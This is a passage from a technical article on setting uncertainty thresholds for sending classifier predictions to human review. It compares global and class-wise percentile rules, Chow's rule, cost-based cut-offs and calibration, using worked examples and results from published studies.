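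A common class can also fill the queue if it is hard for the model to classify. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026) tests a classifier that identifies mosquito species by sound, under recording conditions absent from the training data for those species. When the researchers kept only the 10% of clips with the most confident predictions, they kept 53% of the clips from the best-scoring species and 3% of those from *Anopheles gambiae*, which carries malaria. They kept 6% of the clips from the whole *Anopheles* genus, which supplied 2,851 of the 4,202 clips. If people checked the rest, they would hear 94% of the *Anopheles* clips and about 82% of the others. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact percentages could easily change.

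In the same experiment, the model misidentified all 40 clips of *Anopheles dirus*, yet its average confidence on them was 0.733, joint third-highest among the nine species. A global threshold is unlikely to single out these clips. Thresholds set by predicted class wouldn't target them either, because each clip gets the threshold of the species the model predicted. Even the strictest *Anopheles dirus* threshold would send none of the 40 clips to human review.

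### When one input has several labels

Summing over classes works because each input has one predicted class. It doesn't work for the chest X-ray system of Aperstein and colleagues, where an expert sees an image only if the model is unsure about all four conditions. Suppose the threshold for each condition flags 20% of images. If the same images are flagged for every condition, experts see 20% of all images. If the flags are independent across conditions, experts see 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If no image is flagged for all four conditions, experts see none. An image can also be accepted without review when the model is unsure about three of the four conditions.

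The opposite rule sends an image to an expert if any one of the four answers is doubtful. The load is then at least 20%, and if the doubts are independent, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Under either rule, the 80th percentile alone doesn't determine how many images experts review, so the operator has to count the flagged images on the held-out set and adjust the percentile until the experts can handle the total.

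### Why thresholds by true class can lengthen the queue

Grouping by true class, as in Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes the label coverage of each class but lets the review load vary. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues shows how much the load can grow when the target for label coverage is 90%. Its 3,150 runs combine 15 two-class datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, card fraud and machine failures, with seven types of classifier, three calibration settings and ten random splits.

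| Average over all runs | One threshold | One per true class |
|---|---|---|
| Label coverage of the rare class | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Labels per set | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Share sent to review | 12.5% | 38.3% |
| Sets with both labels | about 8% | about 37% |
| Empty sets | about 4% | about 1% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them. With two classes, the share sent to review is the share of sets with both labels plus the share of empty sets. The average set size is 1 plus the share of sets with both labels minus the share of empty sets. Separate thresholds tripled the review load, and sets with both labels account for all of the increase.

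The single threshold does so badly on the rare class because overall label coverage is an average weighted by how common each class is. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon write this average as a sum over classes, in the same form as the sum for the review load. One of the 15 datasets records faults in the air pressure systems of trucks, and only 1.7% of its cases are failures. With gradient-boosted models, the single threshold put the true label in the set for 0.8% of those failures. It could still reach 90% overall coverage by covering about 91.5% of the other cases.

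Correcting this sends more cases to review, as another invented example shows. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the rare class, and suppose the single threshold is 0.30. The set includes the common label if *p* is at most 0.30 and the rare label if *p* is at least 0.70. If *p* is between these values, the set is empty and a person reviews the case.

Under the class-conditional rule, each true class has its own threshold. The common class supplied nearly all the scores for the single threshold, so its threshold stays near 0.30. The model often gives real members of the rare class a low probability, so covering 90% of them might take a threshold of 0.95, which admits the rare label whenever *p* is at least 0.05.

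| Probability of the rare class | One threshold | One per true class |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | accepted as common | accepted as common |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | accepted as common | both labels, review |
| Between 0.30 and 0.70 | empty set, review | accepted as rare |
| 0.70 or above | accepted as rare | accepted as rare |

The probability range that triggers review has moved from the middle of the scale to just above zero. When one class is much more common than the other, many more cases usually fall between 0.05 and 0.30 than between 0.30 and 0.70, so the queue grows.

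Some of the benchmark's other results are unreliable. Singh and colleagues write that isotonic calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities with a rising step function fitted to labelled data, lowered the review rate of random forests by 6.8 percentage points. In their table, the rate rises from 26.2% to 41.3%. The table is more plausible, because a step function gives many cases the same score, and a threshold that falls on a tie includes all the tied labels. That would also explain why label coverage of the rare class rose to 94%, above the target.

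The cost figures are also inconsistent. For a rule that sends no cases to people, the summary table gives an average cost of 0.340 per case, but the text gives 0.510. Review costs can't explain the gap, because this rule involves no reviews. For the rule that Singh and colleagues recommend, the corresponding figures are 0.021 and 0.313. The lower figure probably excludes review costs, because the same table shows that rule sending 71.9% of cases to people. The label coverage and review rates are more reliable than these cost figures.

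The queue grows much less when the model separates the classes well. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, tested both kinds of threshold on synthetic passport photographs. Their system checks 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses, and requests a new photograph when it can't give a single answer. With a 90% target, separate thresholds raised label coverage of violations from 82% to 90%. The share of checks that led to a retake rose from 7.4% to 10.4%, and the share of sets with both labels rose from 1% to 4%. The 10.4% retake rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across five data splits, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

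Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova then gave the classifiers less information. In the full version, the classifier for each requirement used the results of all 14 automatic checks and seven other outputs, such as head angle. When it had only the check for its own requirement and the seven other outputs, 10% of sets contained both labels. With only the seven outputs, 55% did. Label coverage of violations stayed at or above 90% throughout, so the weaker classifiers kept their coverage by leaving more cases undecided. The full version also has an advantage because each test photograph breaks exactly one requirement, so if one check finds a fault, the other requirements are probably met. Real photographs can break several at once, which might make the queue longer.

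In the passport results, separate thresholds sent fewer violations and more compliant photographs to a retake. A single threshold flagged 80.8% of violations and passed 4.9% as compliant, leaving about 14% for a retake. Separate thresholds flagged 87.8% and passed 3.9%, leaving about 8%. The total number of retakes still rose, so the additional ones must have come from photographs that met the requirement. Violations make up one in 14 checks, which implies that their share of the retake queue fell from roughly 14% to 6%. Similarly, under the invented thresholds above, a violation with a probability of 0.50 leaves the queue because the system now accepts the label "violation", and a compliant photograph with a probability of 0.10 enters it.

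With many classes, the true-class rule can send every case to a person. This happens if just two classes have too few held-out examples for a finite threshold (fewer than nine at a 90% target), because both labels then appear in every set. On iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon found that separate thresholds produced sets averaging 7,430 species.

Even in a two-class problem, a strict enough target can make thresholds infinite. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova also tried to make all 14 sets for a photograph contain the true answer at the same time, with 90% probability. This raised the target for each requirement to 99.3%, and a finite violation threshold then needed at least 139 held-out violations of that requirement. The requirement with the most violations had between 93 and 143, depending on the split. Almost every violation threshold was therefore infinite,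 and every photograph had at least one undecided check. A single threshold for both classes used about 820 held-out images and stayed finite, but 96% of photographs still had at least one undecided check.

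## When does a single threshold catch more errors?

In the three-class example, the global threshold caught 515 errors and separate thresholds caught 320, for the same 2,000 reviews. *Chow's rule* explains the difference. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a classifier that may decline to answer should decline the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. For human review, if confidence is calibrated and all errors are equally serious, this means sending people the predictions most likely to be wrong, whatever their class. No other way of choosing the same number of predictions catches more errors on average.

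### Proof by exchange

Suppose each prediction has a known chance of being wrong, and reviewers correct every error they see. The average number of errors caught is then the sum of these chances over the predictions sent to review.

A single threshold on the chance of error catches at least as many errors, on average, as any other way of choosing a queue of the same length. If a queue includes a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong but leaves out one with a 30% chance, swapping them catches 0.25 more errors on average without making the queue longer. Once no such swaps are left, every prediction in the queue is at least as likely to be wrong as every prediction outside it, which is the queue a single threshold produces. This holds regardless of class, because each caught error counts as one whichever class it came from.

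Separate thresholds leave many of these swaps undone. In the example, 2.5% of the extra class A predictions they send to review are wrong, compared with 39% of the class C predictions they accept instead. The two rules would catch the same number of errors if the 80th percentile fell at the same chance of error in every class, but then every class would have the same threshold.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove the result for any fixed automation rate. They also show that if the operator instead wants to accept as many predictions as possible under a cap on the residual error rate, or pays a set price per review, the best rule is still a cut-off on the chance of error, with only its height changing.

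The proof uses only the order of the predictions, so any uncertainty score that ranks them by their chance of error works. One minus the top probability does this if the probabilities are right. Entropy may not, because it can rate a prediction with a 45% chance of error as more uncertain than one with a 49% chance.

A single cut-off also gave the better overall score in *DRAGON* (2026), which describes a classifier that suggests topics for software repositories. Nobody reviews the suggestions, and the cut-offs only remove doubtful ones. One cut-off for all topics gave an F1 score of 60.8%, compared with 58.1% for a separate cut-off for each topic. F1 combines the share of suggested topics that are correct with the share of correct topics that the classifier suggests. However, the separate cut-offs reduced the share of topics that were never suggested from 15.1% to 6.9%.

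Chow's rule requires the probabilities to be exactly right. When they aren't, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, some set of class thresholds will do at least as well as a single threshold at any review load. This must be true, because the class thresholds can all be set equal. Finding thresholds that do better is harder. Fumera and colleagues found them for two classifiers that identified crops in remote-sensing images, but they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, which favours the more flexible rule. They also chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which needn't be at the same percentile in every class.

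### When errors cost different amounts

Chow's rule can also account for the cost of a review. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at *c*, which is less than 0.5. A prediction should then go to review if its top probability is 1 − *c* or lower. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the cut-off is 0.80. They note that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the top probability falls, so the rule treats predictions at 0.88 and 0.96 the same. Poor calibration therefore does no harm unless it moves a prediction across the cut-off.

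*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes and for errors that do different amounts of damage. It covers software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a missing minus sign matters but a wrong letter in a paragraph may not. Suppose a prediction is correct with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a reviewed prediction is still wrong with probability *r*.

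- Accepting the prediction costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average.
- Reviewing it costs *c* + *rL* on average.

Review is cheaper when *c* + *rL* < (1 − *q*)*L*. Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

With *r* at 0.05 and *c* at 1, the cut-off depends on the loss like this:

| Loss from an error | Review if the chance of being correct is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | never review |
| 4 | 0.70 |
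| 20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

The cut-off stays below 0.95 however large the loss, because reviewers who get 5% of cases wrong can't improve on predictions that are more reliable than they are.

If an error costs 20 in one class and 4 in another, the classes should have cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.70. Those cut-offs might send 3% of the first class to review and 40% of the second. Different costs therefore justify different thresholds, but the formula gives no reason to set them at the same percentile in each class.

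In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) use costs that are much further apart. Their classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assume, for illustration, that missing a warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If reviewers never err, a "cool" prediction should go to review when its chance of error is above 1/100, and a "warm" prediction when its chance of error is above 1/3.

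A single cut-off on expected saving can do both, which no single cut-off on confidence can. Yu and colleagues use one when reviewers can check only a limited number of cases. The expected saving is the chance of error times the cost of that error, minus the cost of the review. Reviewing a "cool" prediction with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected saving of 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. Reviewing a "warm" prediction with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected saving of 0.40 × 3 − 1 = 0.2. Reviewers therefore check the "cool" prediction first, although it is twenty times less likely to be wrong. The exchange proof works as before, with expected saving in place of the chance of error.

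With more than two classes, the loss from an error can depend on the true class as well as the predicted one. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule. For each prediction, the operator averages the loss over the possible true classes, weighted by their probabilities, and sends the prediction to review if the result is at least the loss assigned to a review. The proof is short because the total loss is a sum over predictions, so the operator can choose the option with the lower expected loss for each one separately.

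Setting each class's threshold at the same percentile can look better than using one global confidence threshold when errors in some classes are more harmful than in others. In the three-class example, switching from the global threshold to separate ones catches 20 more class A errors but misses 215 more in classes B and C. The switch is worthwhile if missing a class A error is more than 10.75 times as harmful as missing an error in class B or C.

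| Queue of 2,000 | Review rate of A | Review rate of B | Review rate of C | Error costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1,715 |
| Separate thresholds | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1,720 |
| Mixed | 16% | 20% | 90% | about 1,760 |

The mixed queue still reviews class C heavily, but makes room for more class A predictions by reviewing fewer from class B, where errors are low-cost and less common than in C. It does better than the other two, and a full ranking by expected saving would do at least as well. So even at a cost ratio that favours equal percentiles over a global threshold, equal percentiles aren't the best choice.

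A cost rule needs good estimates of the chance of error near its cut-offs, and these can be hard to get. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate that chance from six kinds of signal, including confidence. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. But over 1,208 test days, its decisions cost 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for a version of Chow's rule that used the classifier's own confidence. The second model sent 44% of days to review, and Chow's rule 31%. With costs like these, the model has to distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and it had only 1,195 training examples, about 98 of them errors. Across 12 other classifiers, the second model beat Chow's rule on six.

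### What a review is worth

Yu and colleagues also show that sending a group of predictions to people raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model is on that group. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate when a larger share of the queue is already correct. In the three-class example, the model is right on 74% of the global queue and 84% of the queue from separate thresholds. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would leave 400 errors in either queue, which is fewer than the 515 originally in the global queue but more than the 320 originally in the queue from separate thresholds.

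Whether a queue is worth reviewing also depends on the price of a review. Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price, which is the error cost that a review policy avoids, divided by the share of cases it sends to people. If every error costs 5 and reviewers are always right, a review is worth 515 × 5 / 2,000 = 1.29 on average in the global queue and 0.80 in the queue from separate thresholds. At a price of 1 per review, the global queue saves money and the other queue loses money.

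Singh and colleagues report that thresholds set by true class, combined with a cost rule, led to lower costs than rejecting predictions on confidence alone. But their cost figures contain inconsistencies, so this is weak evidence against a single threshold.

### A cost-based cut-off for support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests a single cost-based cut-off on a public collection of 47,837 real requests for computer support, each of which must be sent to one of eight queues. The paper assumes that a correct automatic decision costs 0, a person sorting the ticket costs 1, and a wrong automatic decision costs 5. Because these costs are the same for every class, Chow's rule calls for one cut-off. It should be at 0.80, where the expected cost of an automatic decision is 0.20 × 5 = 1, the same as the cost of human review.

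The best cut-off on the held-out set was 0.60. With a logistic regression classifier on word counts, this cut-off reduced the average cost per test ticket from 0.763 to 0.472. Wrong automatic decisions fell from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%, and people sorted 29.5% of tickets. A cut-off of 0.80 would have given an average cost of 0.556, because people would have sorted more than half the tickets.

The gap between 0.80 and 0.60 comes from calibration. Gupta reports the automation rate and accuracy at several cut-offs, from which we can calculate how often the classifier was right at each level of confidence.

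| Confidence | Share of tickets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 19.0% | 53% |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 10.5% | 73% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 10.4% | 85% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 11.4% | 91% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 15.0% | 96% |
| 0.90 or above | 33.7% | 99% |

The classifier was underconfident, and its real accuracy passed 80% at a stated confidence of about 0.60. Chow's rule recommends a threshold at 80% real accuracy, so the search on held-out data found the same point when it chose a stated confidence of about 0.60.

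Gupta repeated the search with 16 combinations of costs. With the cost of sorting by hand fixed at 1, raising the cost of an error from 2 to 20 raised the chosen cut-off from 0.39 to 0.79. In 14 of the 16 settings, the chosen rule was cheaper on test data than both automating everything and automating nothing.

A cost rule can also send every ticket to a person if a classifier isn't worth using, which a percentile threshold can't do. Gupta tested four small and now dated language models on 1,000 tickets, each with two kinds of prompt. The prompts gave the queue names and at most three examples of each, and the best model was right 47.7% of the time. After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups never reached 0.80 confidence, so the rule sent every ticket to a person, at a cost of 1 each. The eighth automated 19 tickets and got them all right. An 80th-percentile threshold would have automated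 about 800 tickets. Even with the best model, at least 323 of those would have been wrong, for an average cost of at least 1.8 per ticket.

### A percentile within each image

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compares a global cut-off with percentiles set within each image instead of each class. A network labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, and people check the uncertain pixels. The per-image rule sends the most uncertain 25% of pixels in every photograph to review. Maganti describes a trade-off built into this rule, which can waste review on an easy image, where even the most uncertain pixels may be correct, and send too few pixels from a hard one.

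The study used two uncertainty scores. One measures how much the network's predictions change when the photograph is flipped or rotated. The other, called Monte Carlo dropout, measures how much they change when random parts of the network are switched off. Maganti reports how much the error rate fell among accepted pixels, and the share of errors caught can be calculated from that and the review load.

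| Uncertainty score | Cut-off | Sent to review | Fall in error rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | Global | 13.2% | 55.1% | 61% |
| Flips and rotations | Per image | 25.0% | 79.5% | 85% |
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 26.5% | 51% |
| Dropout | Per image | 25.0% | 42.4% | 57% |

With flips and rotations, the global cut-off was more efficient. It reduced the error rate by 4.19% for each 1% of pixels sent to review, compared with 3.18% for the per-image rule. This comparison is unfair to the per-image rule, which sent nearly twice as many pixels to review, because later reviews nearly always find fewer errors than earlier ones.

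Maganti also compares the two rules at an equal review load of 20%, where the per-image rule reduced the error rate by 61.3% and the global cut-off reduced it by 44.8%. The 44.8% figure doesn't fit the table above. If reviewing 13.2% of pixels cuts the error rate by 55.1%, also reviewing the next most uncertain pixels can't leave more errors. The two results may come from different versions of the network, and neither shows which rule is better.

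With dropout scores, the global cut-off caught fewer errors than the class-conditional cut-offs, despite requiring more review. By the exchange argument, this can't happen if a given score means the same chance of error in every image, so the meaning of a dropout score probably varied between images. Bad luck may also have contributed, since there were only 20 test photographs and Maganti set the cut-offs on four others.

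Improving the uncertainty score helped more than setting a percentile threshold for each image. Maganti multiplied the dropout score by a measure of how close the pixel's probability was to 50%, then applied one threshold to all images. This caught about 54% of errors while sending 10.9% of pixels to review, whereas the per-image rule had to send 25% of pixels to catch 57%.

### Catching a target share of errors in each class

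An operator may care less about the total number of errors caught than about missing too many in any one class. The operator can then set each class's threshold to catch a target share of its errors, say 90%. A percentile threshold instead fixes how many predictions people check and lets the share of errors caught vary. In the three-class example, thresholds at the 80th percentile caught 87.5% of the errors in class A, 53% in class B and 30% in class C.

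Catching 87.5% of the errors in each of the three classes would take up to about 2,700 reviews and find 512 errors. The global threshold found 515 errors with 2,000 reviews, but it caught only 75% of the errors in class A. Setting thresholds that catch the same share of errors in each class also requires labelled errors from every class.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, set thresholds with a similar aim for prostate cancer radiotherapy. Before treatment, software outlines the prostate and nearby organs on each slice of a scan. A second model then judges whether each outline is acceptable or needs revision, and a clinician checks the judgements it is unsure about. Yan and colleagues chose a separate uncertainty cut-off for each organ so that the model would recognise 98% of the bad outlines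 among those it judged without a clinician's check. This target limits the share of bad outlines the model misses on its own, but doesn't set the share of the model's errors that clinicians must catch.

On test data, the model recognised between 97.9% and 98.6% of the bad outlines for each organ. The review rates needed for this differed widely:

| Organ | Sent to review |
|---|---|
| Urethra | 0% |
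| Femur heads | 1.2% |
| Prostate | 3.2% |
| Penile bulb | 5.1% |
| Rectum | 5.3% |
| Bladder | 6.5% |
| Cauda equina (nerves at the base of the spine) | 8.8% |

The model met the target for the urethra without human review, but an 80th-percentile threshold would still have sent about 197 of the 986 urethra slices to clinicians.

The radiation is aimed at the prostate, so a bad outline there does more harm. Yan and colleagues propose a stricter target of 100% for the prostate, which raised its review rate from 3.2% to 33.9%. On the 602 test slices, that is about 185 more reviews to find roughly four more bad outlines. The stricter threshold makes sense if missing a bad prostate outline is at least 46 times as bad as doing an extra review, which seems plausible for a cancer treatment. The number of extra reviews per bad outline found could be quite different in practice, because half of the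 test set consisted of artificial bad outlines, made by shifting, growing, shrinking or roughening good ones by about two pixels.

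## What if the model's confidence means different things in different classes?

The exchange argument for a single threshold assumes that predictions are ranked by their chance of being wrong. In practice, a global threshold uses the model's confidence instead, and predictions made with 95% confidence may be wrong more often in one class than in another. This doesn't happen if the model has *class-wise calibration*, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy within each class as well as on average across all classes.

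A model can be calibrated on average without being calibrated within each class. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, 950 for a common class and 50 for a rare one. It is right on 874 of the common-class predictions (92%) and 26 of the rare-class ones (52%). That makes 900 correct out of 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated at 90% overall, even though its rare-class predictions at that confidence are right only about half the time.

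For thresholds set by predicted class, the relevant definition comes from Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. Their *top-label calibration* requires that, for every class *c* and confidence level *q*,

P(the true class is *c* | the predicted class is *c* and the confidence is *q*) = *q*.

Ordinary calibration doesn't condition on the predicted class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives another definition, which covers a class's probability even when the model predicts a different class. For example, of all the inputs the model gives a 10% chance of being a cat, a tenth should be cats.

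The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. The 1,000 predictions above form one bin with a gap of zero, but the gaps are 2 and 38 points when the bin is split by predicted class. *Socrates Loss* (2026) warns that common classes can hide miscalibration in rare ones in this way, and also calculates the error for each class.

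*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that even class-by-class figures become unreliable when there are many classes. An accurate classifier with 1,000 classes gives any one class a probability near 0 for about 999 inputs in 1,000, so a measure that uses all the probabilities mostly reflects the ones near 0. Grouping by predicted class avoids that problem, but 25,000 test images then leave only about 25 per class. If the model is right on 80% of those, the standard error of that accuracy is 8 points, even without dividing the 25 images into bins.

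### Why a percentile is unaffected

A class percentile uses only the order of the scores within that class. If the model distorts every score in a class by a strictly increasing function *g*, recomputing the threshold moves it from *t* to *g*(*t*), and the rule flags the same predictions. This holds even if *g* differs between classes. A global percentile also uses only the order of the scores, but it compares them across classes, so it is guaranteed to flag the same predictions only if *g* is the same in every class.

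The distortion must preserve the order, though, and temperature scaling, a very common adjustment, doesn't always do so. It divides the classifier's raw numbers by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Setting *T* to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

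| Class probabilities | Top probability before | Top probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The first prediction was more confident than the second before temperature scaling and is less confident after it. This can happen only with more than two classes. A percentile rule may then flag some different cases after scaling, even within one class.

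### The three-class example with distorted confidence

In the three-class example, the global threshold caught 515 errors because the model was less confident on B and C, where most of the errors were. Now suppose the model is overconfident on those two classes, with an average confidence of 97% on both, although only 85% of its B predictions and 60% of its C predictions are right. On class A, its average confidence is 93.4%, below its accuracy of 98%. Confidence and accuracy both average 94.15% over all 10,000 predictions, so comparing the overall averages would not reveal the problem. Within each class, the predictions are in the same order of confidence as before.

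| Rule | A reviewed | B reviewed | C reviewed | Errors caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 1,900 | 90 | 10 | about 195 | 4.9% |
| Separate percentile thresholds | 1,600 | 300 | 100 | 320 | 3.3% |
| Recalibrate each class, then one threshold | 800 | 750 | 450 | 515 | 0.88% |

With the global threshold, 95% of the queue is now class A. Reviewing 2,000 predictions at random would catch about 117 errors, so confidence still helps a little. But the system accepts 490 of the 500 C predictions, and about 39% of those are wrong. Separate thresholds for each class flag exactly the same cases as before.

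Recalibrating each class makes the confidence scores match the true chance of error again, and a single threshold then catches 515 errors. Separate percentile thresholds catch 62% of that number. They protect the operator from the distortion, but they also ignore that C predictions are much more likely to be wrong than A predictions.

In real models, the distortion may go the other way. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Such models often mistake a rare case for a common one and seldom do the reverse. A rare label is therefore more reliable than its confidence suggests, while a common label may be a missed rare case. A global threshold would send people too many correct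 rare labels and too few wrong common ones. An operator therefore can't tell from class size alone whether the model's confidence is too high or too low.

### Recalibrating each class

Temperature scaling is popular partly because it is simple. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use a single temperature for all classes, which changes the model's confidence but never its predicted label. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that fitting only one number helps prevent overfitting when the dataset is small and has many classes, but that the method does poorly if the model needs a correction of a different shape.

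A single temperature can't correct a difference between classes. Suppose the model gives one image probabilities of 0.95 for "automobile" and 0.05 for "cat", and gives another image 0.05 for "automobile" and 0.95 for "cat". Any single temperature leaves the two predictions with equal confidence, because the formula treats every class the same way. If "automobile" predictions at that level are right 95% of the time and "cat" predictions 70% of the time, no temperature can make the confidence match the accuracy for both.

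Li and colleagues warn that a single temperature can even widen the gap. For example, a two-class model might have 95% confidence on a common class, where it is right 90% of the time, and 80% on a rare class, where it is right 85% of the time. Most examples belong to the common class, so the model looks overconfident overall and the fitted temperature will be above 1. A temperature of 1.34 lowers confidence on the common class to 90%, which matches its accuracy, but also lowers confidence on the rare class from 80% to 74%, leaving it 11 points too low instead of 5.

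Guo and colleagues also describe more flexible corrections. *Vector scaling* gives each class's raw number its own multiplier and offset. *Matrix scaling* lets every class's raw number affect every other's, which takes a million weights for 1,000 classes. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) fits a separate temperature for each predicted class, and its analysis includes the case where these temperatures all stay close to a shared one. This resembles pulling class thresholds towards a global threshold. Both make sense because a small class has too little data to support its own temperature or threshold.

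Li and colleagues choose each class's temperature so that average confidence matches accuracy in that class on labelled data. Their tool, MOVAL, uses this to estimate how accurate a model will be on unlabelled data from a new source, such as another hospital. On real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods. MOVAL also combines several confidence scores, so the class temperatures may account for only part of the improvement. A temperature that makes a class's average confidence correct could still leave confidence wrong near the cut-off, where errors matter most for a review rule.

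Recalibration needs labelled errors from each class, whatever formula it uses. In the three-class example, collecting 50 errors per class would take about 125 labelled predictions from class C, 333 from B and 2,500 from A, where the model is most accurate. Reviewers' past decisions aren't enough on their own, because reviewers see only the most uncertain predictions in each class, so someone also has to label a sample of accepted predictions. Without those labels, an operator who suspects that the classes are miscalibrated differently can still set percentile thresholds.

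### Why wrong probabilities call for several thresholds

Recalibrating each class and then applying one threshold amounts to giving each class its own threshold on the raw confidence. Fumera and colleagues use a similar argument for separate thresholds. They imagine two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The model's probabilities are accurate where the classes are far apart. Where the classes overlap, the probabilities are too high for the first class and too low for the second.

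Suppose the operator wants to accept predictions that are at least 80% likely to be right, and the model reaches that accuracy at a stated confidence of 88% in the first class and 72% in the second. A single cut-off at 80% would accept predictions in the first class with stated confidence between 80% and 88%, which people should have checked. It would also send people predictions in the second class between 72% and 80%, which were good enough to accept. Raising the cut-off to 88% would fix the first mistake but send even more acceptable predictions from the second class to review. Using a cut-off of 88% for the first class and 72% for the second would fix both mistakes.

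To find such thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start by accepting every prediction. They try raising each class's threshold by various amounts, keep the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, and repeat until they reach the permitted review load or accuracy stops rising. The method can miss the best combination of thresholds. With both of their crop classifiers, it beat Chow's rule across review loads up to 20%, though only on the data used for tuning.

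Like unequal error costs, this is a reason to use different thresholds, but not a reason to use equal percentiles. The 80th percentile would fall at 88% and 72% only by chance.

### Local thresholds

The same problem arises with scores that were never meant to be probabilities. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, study classifiers that store a typical example, or prototype, of each class and give a new input the label of the nearest one. They measure certainty by comparing two distances,

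certainty = (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₂ + *d*₁),

where *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest prototype and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. An input at distance 1 from its own prototype and 3 from the next has a certainty of 0.5. In a tightly packed class, an input with that score may lie well outside the cluster and deserve a check. In a spread-out class it may be quite ordinary. A threshold strict enough for the first class would reject most of the second.

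Fischer and colleagues therefore set a *local* threshold for the region around each prototype. In their experiments each class had one prototype, so each predicted class had its own threshold. They chose the thresholds on training data and tested them on separate data, which makes their comparison more reliable than the one in the crop experiment.

On an artificial dataset of five clusters with very different spreads, local thresholds clearly beat a global one for two of the three types of classifier. A global threshold was already close to the theoretical optimum for the third type, which learns a separate distance measure around each prototype. On two overlapping clusters, local and global thresholds gave almost identical results for all three types. Across four real datasets, simple models with room for improvement gained most from local thresholds, while flexible, accurate models often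 gained little. Much of the benefit of separate thresholds seems to come from compensating for a poor confidence score, so a better model may remove the need for them.

Fischer and colleagues compared the two rules on a classifier that used 32 steroid measurements from urine to distinguish malignant from benign adrenal tumours in 147 patients. The rules performed almost equally up to a review load of about 10%, and local thresholds were more accurate above that. The results were averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, but all the splits drew on the same 45 malignant cases.

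These thresholds are also tuned, to catch as many errors as possible for each correct prediction sent to review. This can treat regions very unequally. In the paper's example, the operator can send at most three correct predictions to review across three regions. Allowing one in each region catches 9 errors, while allowing all three in the third region catches 25.

The experiments plot accuracy on accepted cases against the share accepted. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) argues that curves like these don't show each class's share of the cases or which classes the model confuses. A local rule could score higher on such a curve while accepting almost no cases from one class.

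### Tuning thresholds to each class's error rate

*SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose a maximum error rate for each class. The method uses class thresholds to build a set of candidate labels for each prediction, as Mondrian conformal prediction does, and sends any set with multiple labels to an expert. It searches for thresholds that meet all the error limits with as few reviews as possible.

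The search minimises

share of cases sent to review + 10,000 × the sum, over classes, of (excess error rate)²,

where the excess is how far a class's error rate exceeds its limit. One percentage point of excess in one class adds 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, as much as sending every case to an expert. The search adjusts one threshold at a time while holding the others fixed, and starts again from ten random positions.

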